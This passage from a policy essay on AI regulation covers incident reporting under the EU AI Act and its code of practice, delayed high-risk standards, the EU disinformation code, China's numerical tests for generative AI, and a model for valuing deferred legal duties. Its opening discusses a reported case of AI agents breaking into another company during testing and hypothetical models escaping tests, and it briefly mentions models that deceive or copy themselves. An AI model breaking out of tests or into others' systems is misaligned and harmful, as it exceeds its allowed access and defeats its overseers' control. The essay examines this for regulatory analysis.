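If the agents did look for a weakness in RubyGems and failed, the incident would naturally be called a near miss. The Act does not use that term, but Hennis notes that the Code treats a near miss as a reason for a company to reassess its framework or update its Model Report, and as evidence to consider when it looks for new risks. The Code does not require a separate report to the AI Office for a near miss alone, because the chairs weakened the passage in the first draft that required one. If that passage had survived, OpenAI would have had far less room to stay silent about RubyGems, and the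 AI Office might not have had to rely on outside researchers to learn of it.

### Can a voluntary text reach further than the law?

The Code applies to a model's whole life, including development before release, and act legal notes that this includes the Code's commitment on incidents. Under the Code, signatories should therefore report an escape during testing even if Küsters is right about the Act.

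| What happens | The Act, if testing before release is exempt | The Act, if it is not | The Code, for signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model breaks into another company during a test | No report | Report without undue delay, if the incident is serious | Report within five days |
| A released model does the same during a test | Report without undue delay, if the incident is serious | The same | Report within five days |
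| A model tries to break in but fails | No report | No report | No separate report, but the company must take it into account |

A signatory that ignored the first row of the table would break a promise, but if the exemption applies, it would not break the law, and the Commission could not fine it. Neither the Code's drafters nor the AI Office can create a duty that the Act excludes. Küsters suggests that the Commission could clarify reporting through the Code or guidance, which would help companies that want to report but don't know how, but would not bind companies that have decided not to report. Even common rules under Article 56 could only implement Articles 53 and 55, so they could not override an exemption elsewhere in the Act.

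The promise may still have legal consequences later. Suppose a developer's unreleased model breaks out of a test on 1 March, and the developer releases the model on 1 June without disclosing the escape. From the release date at the latest, Article 55 requires the developer to have assessed and mitigated the model's risks, and the escape is the most important evidence about those risks. If the developer leaves it out of the Model Report, the AI Office can argue that the developer inadequately assessed the risks of a released model.

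If the developer cancels the release, the law never applies to the model. The same is true if the developer keeps the model for internal use, unless that use counts as putting the model on the market. The Commission thinks it can count when a company needs the model for a service it sells. This gap matters because a company's most capable model may spend months inside the company before anyone else sees it. Only the Code's reporting commitment covers these cases, and it doesn't bind companies that haven't signed.

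A company that breaks its commitments would also find it harder to rely on the Code in other matters, because the AI Office could treat it more like a non-signatory and ask it to demonstrate compliance point by point. For a company with several models on the European market, that could cost more than reporting would. But this deterrent works only if the office learns that the company failed to report, and with unreleased models the office usually depends on the company, a whistleblower or the victim to tell it.

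So the Code can go further than the law where companies cooperate or have other reasons to fear the regulator. It did so at most once in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI reported a break-in that was already widely known. An explicit requirement in the Act to report incidents during testing would have done more. Lawmakers amended the Act in July, the month of the break-in, but they had adopted the text before OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the incident.

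### How later guidance can sharpen a commitment

The AI Office can do more with wording that is merely vague. On 28 October 2026 the EU's publications office released the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on Commitment 8 of the Code's safety chapter. That commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk, requires the company to define clear responsibilities, give the people who hold them appropriate resources, and promote a healthy risk culture.

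The Code sets out four kinds of responsibility, so companies need somewhat more than an organisation chart to meet it. In risk management terms, some people own a risk and decide how to handle it, others support and monitor them, others give independent assurance that the arrangements work, and a senior body oversees the whole. The Code leaves companies to work out how to fill these roles and how far they must keep them apart.

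The report interprets the commitment using the ordinary meaning of its words, then the surrounding text and related law, and finally its purpose. It also considers proportionality, so that a small company need not copy the structure of a large one. It then compares the commitment with best practice in other safety-critical industries and recommends what companies should do first, with a detailed checklist for allocating responsibilities.

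Suppose a developer makes its head of product responsible for the risk of cyberattacks and lets the same person certify that the safeguards work. The developer could argue that this arrangement satisfies the words "clear responsibilities". An official with a checklist that separates ownership of a risk from assurance could object at once, without knowing anything about cyberattacks. The comparison with other industries also helps, because officials who looked only at AI developers would learn only what those developers already do, and all of them might be doing too little, as the tug owners without radios were.

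The report's recommendations are not rules, and a company may reject them. The Code's recitals require signatories to read the Code in accordance with guidance from the AI Office, but it is unclear whether a research report counts as such guidance. That question would matter less if the AI Office began to use the checklist in its requests for information, because companies would then have to answer it item by item.

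The checklist also covers only part of the commitment. The report concentrates on the allocation of responsibilities, which it describes as most in need of clarification, and offers only priorities for "appropriate" resources and a "healthy risk culture", which are arguably the vaguer terms. The ban on retaliation against whistleblowers ended up in the measure on risk culture, so a checklist there might have restored some of what the drafters took out.

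The report appeared more than fifteen months after the Code and almost three months after the Commission gained the power to fine. If the AI Office covered one commitment every few months, it would need years to cover all ten in the safety chapter, and it would have to revise the early reports before finishing the last.

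## What happened to other rules that left their details for later

The general-purpose Code was finished about ten weeks late, but the duties it explains began on schedule. Three other sets of rules that left details for later had different results. The technical standards for the AI Act's high-risk systems were so late that lawmakers postponed the duties. The EU's code against online disinformation became much more detailed, but companies withdrew promises just before it gained legal weight. In China, officials issued broad duties for chatbots and added numerical tests less than eight months later.

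### How the AI Act delegates its high-risk rules

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists high-risk uses such as scoring exams, sorting job applications, deciding who gets credit and assisting in surgery. Articles 9 to 15 of the Act require systems for these uses to have risk management, good data, records, human oversight, accuracy and security. Article 17 also requires a quality management system, which is a set of internal procedures for doing all this reliably.

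Article 15 is worded about as openly as Article 55. It requires "appropriate levels" of accuracy but, as Paul and Nandy (2026) point out in *Governance-as-Code*, gives no number, so anyone who wants a pass mark has to choose one. They imagine a chatbot that advises on creditworthiness. Its rate of made-up answers rises from 4% to 9% after the company updates the chatbot's source documents. Article 15 doesn't settle whether 9% is too high or whether 4% was low enough.

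Technical standards are supposed to help with such questions. In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, the European Commission explained that EU product law has worked this way since 1985. The legislation sets "essential requirements", and the standards bodies write the technical detail. For the AI Act, the steps are:

1. The Commission sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies.
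2. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, writes a draft.
3. National standards bodies organise public comments and vote on the text.
4. The Commission checks the result against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

According to the European Commission's request to the two bodies, only the last step gives companies the presumption of conformity, and the presumption again extends only to the requirements that a technical standard covers. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and follows a cited technical standard on data. An authority that considers the company's data inadequate has to prove it, but the company still has to show by other means that the software is accurate enough.

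Most members of JTC 21 come from industry, but seven Commission officials were registered as observers when the Commission replied to the Ombudsman. The officials explain the Act to the drafters and watch for problems, but they don't vote or draft. The Commission can refuse to cite a finished text, but it says it may not interfere with the technical content if the text meets the legal requirements. The European Parliament or a member state can object after citation, and the Commission then decides whether to withdraw the reference.

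Corporate Europe Observatory, the group that investigated the drafting of the Code, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work. This is hard for outsiders to check, because when the group asked for the experts' affiliations, the Commission replied that it had no access to documents showing them. Officials can judge a draft without knowing who employs its authors, but they are less likely to notice when five experts who object to the same clause work for companies with the same interest.

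In November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission had by then proposed a new law on European standardisation in general (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026).

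### What the Commission can do if the drafters are late

Lawmakers foresaw that technical standards might not appear. Article 41 of the AI Act, included in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets the Commission write "common specifications" and adopt them through an implementing act. A company that follows them gets the same presumption of conformity it would get from following the standards, while one that doesn't must show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

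The Commission can use this power if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate, but only if it also expects no suitable reference to appear in the Official Journal within a reasonable period. The power is therefore hard to use when a committee is expected to finish within a few months, even if its finish date has been slipping for two years.

The Commission's first request, from May 2023, set a deadline of April 2025, according to slides published by the Council of the European Union. In 2025 the Commission replaced that request with one that moved the deadline to August 2026. The later date was realistic because the drafters needed more time, but it probably also meant that they were no longer late for the purposes of Article 41.

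### Two missed deadlines

The first deadline was ambitious. The Commission sent its request more than a year before the Act was published, so the committee began work on a law whose text could still change. After the Act was published in July 2024, the committee had nine months left. By April 2025, the two bodies were saying that the work would probably run into 2026 (Kroet, 2025, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*).

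The second deadline was August 2026, the same month the high-risk duties were due to begin. Even if the committee had finished on time, there would have been no time for the Commission to check the texts or for companies to apply them. The Council's slides projected delivery in the third or fourth quarter of 2026, after the duties were meant to start.

The delay has mostly mundane explanations. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standardisation, lists the complexity of the subject, the standards bodies' limited resources and the difficulty of reaching consensus in an unusually large and diverse committee. Existing international work also didn't cover some of what the Act requires. None of this shows that companies delayed the drafting on purpose, although a company that wanted to could easily have done so by raising more technical points.

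In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took exceptional measures, including a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, with the aim of having the technical standards available by the end of 2026 (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). A smaller group can write faster, but it was unlikely to include experts from organisations that had struggled to find anyone for the full committee.

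### How far the technical standards caused the postponement

In July 2026 lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties. For uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring and credit, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The European Union's amending law cites late technical standards as a main reason, but it also cites missing common specifications, missing guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities. The Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*. Member states had until August 2025 to name a contact point for supervising the market, but only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026,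 according to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

If the technical standards had been ready in April 2025, companies would have had 16 months to prepare, and the argument that they didn't know what to do would have been much weaker. But many countries would still have had no functioning authority to enforce the duties. A delay this long probably wouldn't have happened if the standards had been on time, but their lateness didn't make it inevitable.

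Lawmakers could also have let the duties begin without technical standards, or started them on time and delayed the fines, as they had done for general-purpose models. But the high-risk rules apply to far more companies, many of them small, so lawmakers had a better reason to wait.

There was also political pressure for the postponement. European chief executives asked for a two-year pause in 2025, and companies eventually got 16 months for the high-risk uses listed in the Act. The same amending law softened duties that had nothing to do with technical standards. The Act had required companies to do their best to ensure a "sufficient level" of knowledge about AI among their staff. Now they only have to take measures to support the development of that knowledge, and the law adds that they needn't guarantee any particular level. The article keeps its heading but imposes a weaker duty, which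 is a small example of the dilution that critics of vague wording fear.

The Commission had at first proposed that the high-risk duties begin six or twelve months after it confirmed that technical standards or other guidance were available, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028. The European Parliament and Council kept only the latest dates, as fixed start dates. Slow drafting therefore no longer postpones the duties automatically, though they also can't start early if the drafters finish early. Lawmakers have already postponed the duties once, however, and some companies may reasonably expect them to do so again.

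### A temporary delay with permanent effects

The new dates also affect which systems the duties cover, because a high-risk system that is on the market before the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. If one copy was lawfully sold before then, the amending law extends this exemption to every later copy of the same type and model.

Suppose a company sells its first copy of a program for ranking job applicants on 1 December 2027. It may keep selling the unchanged program for years without meeting Articles 9 to 15. A rival that starts selling two days later must comply from the first copy. Because lawmakers postponed the cutoff, every such product launched in the 16 months after August 2026 gets the same exemption.

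Companies update software often, so many systems should lose the exemption fairly soon. But the law leaves the meaning of "significant" open, and a company has a reason to describe its updates as minor. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them. In the meantime, discrimination and data protection laws still apply to the ranking program, but the company doesn't yet have to produce the records and tests that would make discrimination easier to prove.

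### Where the technical standards stand

The first technical standard for the Act, EN 18286, covers quality management. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* says the consumer organisation ANEC contributed from the beginning. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication at the end of July, days before the duties would originally have begun. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, the Commission's decision citing the standard took effect on 14 October.

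BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) connects EN 18286 to Article 17. The standard should help the company with the ranking program organise its testing and keep its records. But Article 17 concerns the company's procedures, so the company can follow them and still not know how many qualified applicants its program may wrongly reject.

Most of the other texts were much further from completion. In July 2026, Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) listed drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and logging that were still open for public comment. The drafts on bias and on data quality, which matter most for hiring software, were with the Commission and due to go out for comment in September.

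EN 18286 gives some idea of how long the rest will take. Its draft went out for public comment in late 2025, and the Commission cited it about a year later. If the draft on bias takes equally long, a citation would come around September 2027, roughly three months before the duties begin. One more round of disagreement could take up that time. The aim of having everything available by the end of 2026 will almost certainly not be met.

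The remaining standards may still prove demanding. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief by the Commission's scientists, describes what they should contain, and the Commission can refuse to cite a weak one. So far, the high-risk rules support the critics' case mainly on timing, since the duties don't yet require anything but haven't clearly become weaker in substance.

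### The Disinformation Code

In 2018 the EU had no law that required online platforms to limit disinformation. The Commission asked the industry for a code instead, and Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and several advertising associations signed one that October. It contained 15 commitments on subjects such as fake accounts and political advertising. Companies could choose which to accept, and nobody could penalise a company for breaking one.

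The companies and advertisers wrote this first code themselves. Before anyone signed it, a separate board of media organisations, academics, fact-checkers and consumer representatives objected that it contained no meaningful commitments or measurable objectives, so nobody would be able to monitor it.

The evaluations mostly proved the board right. In 2020 the Commission found that the code had created a useful framework for dialogue, but that companies applied it inconsistently, lacked shared definitions and reported too little data to judge the results. The European Court of Auditors concluded in *Disinformation affecting the EU* (2021) that the code had failed to hold the platforms accountable.

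The Commission then published guidance on how to strengthen the code, and 34 organisations, now including fact-checkers and civil society groups, signed a new version in June 2022. It had 44 commitments and 128 specific measures. The largest platforms had to report every six months, using indicators such as the number of fake accounts removed and the amount of advertising revenue denied to sites that spread disinformation. On paper this was a large improvement, and no new law required anyone to sign. But the companies knew that binding rules were coming, because EU lawmakers had agreed on the Digital Services Act two months earlier. That law requires very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to public debate and elections, and allows fines of up to 6% of global turnover.

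Signatories could easily leave the new code. Twitter withdrew in May 2023, three months after the Commission criticised its first report for its lack of data. That September, the company TrustLab published a pilot study, carried out for the code's signatories, of disinformation on six platforms in Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Twitter, by then renamed X, had the highest share of disinformation among the posts the researchers found. This doesn't show that leaving the code increased disinformation on X, because the company had also changed its owner, staff and moderation policies.

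In February 2025 the Commission and the EU's board of national regulators endorsed the code as a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, effective 1 July. Signing is still voluntary, but independent auditors must now check each year whether very large platforms have kept the commitments they signed. The Commission can also use the code as a benchmark when it judges whether a platform has reduced its risks.

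Companies reacted by promising less. In January 2025, Google told the Commission that it would withdraw from the code's commitments on fact-checking before the code gained its new status. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin non-profit, compared the measures the largest platforms had signed up to in 2022 with those they signed up to in early 2025. It found that they had dropped about 31% of the measures, with particularly large cuts in fact-checking.

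Some of those measures may have been irrelevant to the services concerned, and companies were also under pressure from American politicians who regarded fact-checking as censorship. But the timing fits the explanation that companies made fewer promises because promises became riskier once an auditor would check them and a regulator might rely on the result. The remaining promises may still be more useful than the longer list, because companies had kept many of the earlier ones poorly. The European Digital Media Observatory, a network of researchers and fact-checkers, examined the platforms' reports for the first half of 2024 and found large gaps between commitments and practice, with little evidence of what the measures achieved.

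X was still bound by the law after it left the code. In December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million under the Digital Services Act for misleading users with its paid blue checkmarks, keeping an inadequate public archive of advertisements and obstructing researchers' access to data. The code includes commitments on advertising archives and data for researchers, but the Commission could fine X only because the law separately requires both. Where the law has no equivalent duty, as with paying fact-checkers, a company that drops the commitment faces a much lower risk of a penalty.

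### China's numerical tests

China's Interim Measures for generative AI apply to services offered to the public. The Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, published them with six other government bodies in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. The measures require companies to keep illegal content out of their services, prevent discrimination and improve the quality of training data.

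Officials had softened the wording before the rules were final. The April 2023 draft for public comment required generated content to be "true and accurate", but the final version required only effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable. The draft also gave companies three months to retrain a model to stop it repeating an illegal answer, and the final version replaced this deadline with a duty to act promptly. Someone comparing only these two texts would probably have concluded that the companies had won.

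The detail came soon afterwards. On 29 February 2024 the national committee for cybersecurity standards, known as TC260, published a technical document on basic security requirements for generative AI. It lists 31 risks in five groups, from inciting people to overthrow the government to discrimination, violations of privacy and inaccurate answers in fields such as medicine. Companies must test for them in several ways:

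| What the company tests | Minimum size of the test | Result required |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 randomly chosen items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions covering the 31 risks | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
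| Harmless questions on sensitive subjects | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

The last two rows work together because a model that refused everything would pass the refusal test but fail the test with harmless questions. A company also may not use a source of training data if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or harmful.

The numbers rule out the ten-question test that a company might call adequate under a vaguer law. A model that answers a quarter of risky questions unacceptably would still get through ten questions without a mistake about once in 18 attempts (0.75^10 ≈ 0.056). With 1,000 questions and a pass mark of 90%, it would have practically no chance of passing.

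But the company writes the question bank. The document sets how many questions it needs and which risks they must cover, but it can't set their difficulty, so a company could write 2,000 easy ones. The 90% pass mark would also be dangerously low for some subjects, since a model could give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. The numerical requirements mainly cover the content of answers, above all political content. The document also tells companies to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help someone make chemical weapons, but it sets no pass mark for any of these.

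### How officials apply the document

The document is not binding. In 2025 China turned it into a national technical standard, which took effect on 1 November that year and is also formally only a recommendation. The standard matters because the Interim Measures separately require a company whose service could influence public opinion to complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. In practice this works much like a licence, and companies show that they have passed the tests when they apply.

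Officials also ask their own questions, which makes it riskier for a company to rely on an easy question bank. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that officials were testing models at several Chinese companies. An employee of one company told the newspaper that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons, and that passing took months of guessing and adjusting. So even with numerical tests, much of the decision is left to the regulator.

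The regulator approved services before the technical document was final. By its own count, 302 generative AI services had completed the filing by the end of 2024, 238 of them during that year. The other 64 must have done so in 2023, when companies had only the broad duties and, from October, a draft of the document. The law still applied without the missing detail, but officials had more discretion, and companies had to find out case by case what officials wanted.

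The regulator also acts against services that are already available. In the first phase of a campaign that began in April 2025, it reported taking action against more than 3,500 AI products, including some that had skipped the required filing.

This is the clearest of the three cases in which later detail made a softened duty more demanding, but the result isn't necessarily good. The first group of risks in the document is violations of "core socialist values", so a company that follows it closely will build a model that avoids criticising the government. The same method could be used for a test for chemical weapons or one for political loyalty.

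### Comparing the three cases

| | High-risk AI in the EU | Disinformation Code | Generative AI in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the detail? | A standards committee, mostly people from industry | Companies at first, later with other signatories and Commission guidance | A national committee with members from government and industry |
| Was there a deadline? | Yes, April 2025 and then August 2026 | Only political targets | None in the Interim Measures |
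| What applied without it? | Nothing yet, because lawmakers postponed the duties | No specific duty until the Digital Services Act | The broad duties, with case-by-case approval |
| Who enforced it? | National authorities, many of them not yet in place | Nobody at first, then the Commission under the Digital Services Act | A regulator that can keep a service off the market |

Deadlines explain little about how soon the details were written. The high-risk rules had the most formal deadlines, and the drafters missed the first completely and had one text ready by the second. China's measures set no date, but the technical document appeared within eight months. A deadline probably helps only if missing it hurts someone. CEN and CENELEC faced no penalty for being late, and the companies that had supplied most of the experts got more time.

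Industry participation doesn't distinguish the cases well either, because companies took part in all three. They had the most control over the 2018 Disinformation Code, which was also the weakest text, as critics of deferral would expect. But companies also belong to the Chinese committee, whose document is the most specific of the three.

The results fit better with what companies had to do while the detail was missing. In China, companies still needed approval even without clear tests, and they could lose months guessing what the regulator wanted, so they had a reason to welcome a precise document, even a demanding one. A European company selling hiring software, by contrast, gains time while the technical standards are late, even if it would prefer certainty. The signatories of the 2018 Disinformation Code lost nothing by keeping it vague, since no law would have required more of them.

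The general-purpose Code fits this pattern fairly well. The duties were due to take effect whether or not the Code was ready, so companies had little to gain by delaying it.

How seriously companies take the rules also depends on the enforcer's power. Companies treated the Chinese tests as compulsory because the regulator could bar companies from the market. They took the Disinformation Code more seriously once the Commission gained power over the same subjects, but they could still drop the commitments they liked least. When companies can drop individual commitments, a code can lose content just as enforcement makes the rest more valuable.

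### What three cases cannot prove

These cases illustrate different outcomes and aren't a random sample of deferred rules. Other laws may have left companies unsure what was required without producing useful detail, and some may have produced good technical standards on time with little attention. An estimate of how often deferral works would have to include those laws too.

Three cases are also too few to show which of the four features explains the outcomes. Even if each feature could take only two values, there would be 16 combinations, and three cases can cover at most three. It is particularly hard to separate the effect of what applied while details were missing from the effect of who enforced it, because the Chinese regulator both applied the broad duties and approved the services. Companies may have wanted clear tests because vagueness hurt them, or officials may have written the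 tests they wanted and could make companies follow them.

Rost (2026) faces a similar difficulty in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, which compares six ways of governing AI, and accepts that so few cases can reveal patterns but not causes. The difficulty is greater here because China differs from the EU in its courts, its press and its companies' freedom to object, any of which could explain why its tests came faster. The systems being tested also differ. Officials can put 1,000 questions to a chatbot in a few days, but finding out whether hiring software treats applicants fairly takes much longer.

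More detail also doesn't prove that a rule protects people better. The Chinese document has the clearest numbers, but nobody has shown that they made people safer. The Disinformation Code went from 15 commitments to 44, but there is no good evidence that disinformation fell.

The outcome of the high-risk case is also still open. If the technical standard on bias arrives in autumn 2027 with demanding tests and authorities begin enforcing it that December, the delay will look like a harmful interruption. If lawmakers postpone the duties again, it will be much harder to argue that the detail was only late.

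## How to estimate the strength of a duty whose details come later

When lawmakers replace a precise duty with a reference to a future code, campaigners have to decide whether the result is a win before the code exists. Earlier deferrals produced anything from numerical tests to postponed duties, so listing the likely outcomes and estimating how probable each one is and how much it would require is more useful than a single verdict.

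### A spread of outcomes

Suppose lawmakers leave the invented bill's chemical-weapons test and 72-hour reporting deadline to a code. If the original duty has a strength of 1, each possible code's score is the share of the original demands on companies that it would keep. A strong code might require a good test but allow five days for reports. A middling one might require testing but let each company choose its own pass mark. The code might also arrive years late or require only "appropriate testing". Either outcome would score slightly above zero, because a developer that tested nothing would still break the law. All the figures are illustrative.

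| Outcome | Probability | Strength | Probability × strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong code | 30% | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Middling code | 40% | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Late or empty code | 30% | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Expected strength | | | 0.47 |

If the precise duty would have passed anyway, deferring the detail cost 1 − 0.47 = 0.53, or about half its strength.

A code could also score above 1 if its drafters added dangers that the bill missed, such as an attack on a power station. The example leaves this out for simplicity, but anyone who caps the scale at 1 in a real case is assuming that deferral can only weaken the duty.

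### When deferral is the better bargain

If the precise duty had only a 40% chance of passing, and the alternative was no law at all, its expected strength was 0.4 × 1 = 0.40. The deferred duty, at 0.47, was then the better choice. The two are equal in expected strength when the precise duty has a 47% chance of passing.

*Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) describes a real choice of this kind. Congress passed a bill that set an April 2008 deadline for American troops to leave Iraq. President George W. Bush vetoed it, and the Democrats didn't have the votes to override him. The Act that eventually passed replaced the deadline with vague metrics. The precise version had almost no chance of becoming law, so by this calculation even a weak substitute was better than the deadline.

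Sponsors who gave up a precise duty have a reason to say afterwards that it could never have passed. They may also overestimate how much support vague wording wins. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) scored the ambiguity of statements from online public consultations in Taiwan and Austria, and found that the more ambiguous ones did not win broader support across opposing groups. In British discussion groups, ambiguity mainly turned strong agreement into mild agreement. The researchers accept that vagueness may still help politicians bargain with each other, which is the case that matters most here.

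The comparison also assumes that no later law follows if the precise bill is defeated. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53 a year later. If defeat left a 50% chance of getting the deferred duty afterwards, holding out for the precise one would be worth 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.47 = 0.54, and deferral would be the worse choice. But the deferred version can also fail, as SB 1047 did.

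The probabilities are guesses, as they are in the Hand formula, but one can check how wrong they must be to change the answer. If the relative odds of a strong and a middling code stay the same, deferral is better than a precise duty with a 40% chance of passing unless the risk of a late or empty code exceeds 43%.

An average can also hide the risk that a duty will be too weak to work. *Delegation and Lobbying* (2025) notes that recent research treats delegation as a form of risk management. A safety duty that is half as strong may not give half the protection. Suppose only a test as good as the strong code's would catch a dangerous model. The deferred duty then has a 30% chance of working, so the precise duty, with its 40% chance of passing, is the better choice after all.

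### Delay, enforcement and ageing

A deferred duty requires little while companies wait for the detail. Suppose the precise duty would have applied for five years and the code takes the first of those years to arrive. If the deferred duty has a strength of 0.1 in that year and 0.47 in the other four, its average is (0.1 + 4 × 0.47) ÷ 5, or just under 0.40. A second year without detail would lower the average to 0.32. A delay counts only if the duty would otherwise have applied during it. By that measure, the delay to the EU's general-purpose Code did not weaken the duty, unlike the delay to the technical standards for high-risk systems.

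Enforcement may fail for either version. If it fails equally often for both, their values fall in proportion and the break-even chance stays the same, but unequal enforcement changes it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the regulator would enforce the precise duty but a 60% chance for the deferred one, because proving a breach of the deferred duty takes more expertise. Suppose also that companies ignore a duty that nobody enforces, which is too pessimistic for many of them. The precise duty is then worth 0.80 if it passes, and the deferred duty 0.24.

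Precise duties can also go out of date. If the statutory test loses a fifth of its original strength each year, its strength over five years is 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, an average of 0.6. The allowance for enforcement reduces this to 0.48. The 72-hour deadline wouldn't go out of date in this way, so a more careful estimate would apply the deduction only to the test. The code would also lose strength unless somebody updated it.

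| Complications included | Deferred duty | Precise duty, if it passes | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 1.00 | 47% |
| One year without detail | 0.40 | 1.00 | 40% |
| Also uneven enforcement | 0.24 | 0.80 | 30% |
| Also an ageing test | 0.24 | 0.48 | 50% |

The last break-even chance is close to the first only because these invented complications happen to offset each other. It would be much lower if the test aged more slowly or the code took longer to arrive.

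### Counting one loss twice

Vague wording makes a duty harder to enforce, so it is easy to deduct for vagueness twice. Suppose someone gives the middling code 0.5 because a developer could ask its model ten easy questions and the regulator couldn't prove that this was inadequate. If they then multiply by 0.6 because vague duties are hard to enforce, they count the same weakness again and the code ends up at 0.3.

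One way to avoid counting the same weakness twice is to score what the code would require if a competent regulator applied it, and to count problems of proof and staffing only in the enforcement figure. Another is to estimate directly what companies will do and make no separate deduction for enforcement. Delay should also be counted only once. In the example, the late or empty code already has a strength of 0.1 in every year, so the year without detail doesn't lower its score again.

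Using published scores can lead to the same error. *Freeing the Law with LOCUS* (2026), which covers American local ordinances, rates laws for "enforcement discretion". The rating is high when vague or commonly met conditions expose many people to enforcement and officials have wide freedom to choose which of those people to act against. That suits a search for laws that officials could use capriciously. But anyone who had already marked a duty down for vague wording would count the wording twice by using this rating as the enforcement figure.

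### What published measures can supply

Political scientists have scored statutes for delegation for decades. The index that Epstein and O'Halloran used has this formula:

- r is the share of a law's major provisions that delegate a decision to the executive.
- c is the share of 14 types of constraint that appear in the law, multiplied by r.
- The executive's discretion is r − c.

If 12 of a law's 40 provisions delegate authority and the law contains seven types of constraint, r is 0.30, c is 0.15 and the law's score is 0.15.

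The index measures how much lawmakers leave to the executive, not how vague the law is. Changing "within 72 hours" to "promptly" would not affect the score if a court had to interpret the word. The Equal Pay Act of 1963 scores zero, although courts have had to decide what counts as equal work.

The index also fits codes of practice badly. Migliorati (2020), in *Where does implementation lie?*, applied a version of it to 309 EU laws, counting delegation to national authorities and to the Commission and recording whether an EU agency was involved. None of these categories fits well for a code that independent experts write and companies may refuse to sign. She also found that an agency's discretion can hardly be measured from the law that gives it work, because the agency's tasks and limits are usually set out in the separate act that founded it. Someone who scores the AI Act without reading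 the Code has a similar problem.

An evaluator learns almost nothing by asking only whether a law delegates. *How many major US laws delegate to federal agencies?* finds that more than 99% of major American laws from 1947 to 2016 do. Epstein and O'Halloran had found no delegation in 25 of the laws they studied, or about 10%, so even this yes-or-no answer depends on the method.

Finer scores depend even more on how they are calculated. *Concepts and measures of bureaucratic constraints in European Union laws* (Franchino, Migliorati and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of measuring how tightly a law constrains those who implement it. The first is the share of 12 types of constraint that appear in the law. The second is the total number of constraints divided by the number of major provisions. An EU regulation on infrastructure funding scores 0.58 by the first method and 0.08 by the second,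 while two directives on the training of nurses and midwives score 0.08 by the first and about 0.37 by the second. Which of these laws counts as stricter with its implementers therefore depends on the method.

Computers can score many more laws, but not always reliably. *Measuring Discretion and Delegation in Legislative Texts* (Vannoni, Ash and Morelli, 2020) describes a program that uses grammar to identify who "shall" or "may" do what. Across more than 150 European laws, the program's counts accounted for 44% of the variation in hand-coded counts of delegation, but only 6% for constraints. *Identifying delegation and constraints in legislative texts* (Franchino, Migliorati and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer program that agrees much better with human coders and covers 9,319 EU laws, though none later than 2019. But grammar doesn't show how demanding a duty is, because "shall take reasonable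 care" and "shall report within 72 hours" have the same structure.

The measure by Dong and colleagues is closer to what an evaluator needs, because it tests how people apply the wording to particular cases. Readers judge whether a text permits each case. If x is their average answer, from 0 for "prohibited" to 1 for "permitted", the disagreement on that case is

4 × x × (1 − x)

and the text's score is the average over all cases. Take the developer that learns of a failed test on Monday and reports it on Friday. Under "within 72 hours", every reader should say that it broke the law, so the disagreement is zero. Under "without undue delay", 24 of 30 readers might say so and six might disagree. Then x is 0.2 and the disagreement is 0.64.

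Lawmakers could use this to compare two drafts of a clause and find the cases it leaves open. But the scores are meaningful only for texts tested on the same cases and readers. They also measure disagreement, not strictness, so a clause that plainly allowed a company to wait a month would also score zero for the Friday report. Language models can stand in for human readers, but in the one test against people, on 20 campus speech policies, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.48. Dong and colleagues leave for later work the question of whether the scores predict disputes once a law is in force.

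These measures can describe the text lawmakers passed, but they can't give the probability that the code will be strong, middling or empty. Even the link between detailed statutes and faithful implementation had weak support as late as 2018, when Vakilifathi wrote in *What is the Effect of Statutory Discretion on Agency Loss?* that prominent studies assumed it and nobody had yet verified it empirically.

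### How news changes the estimate

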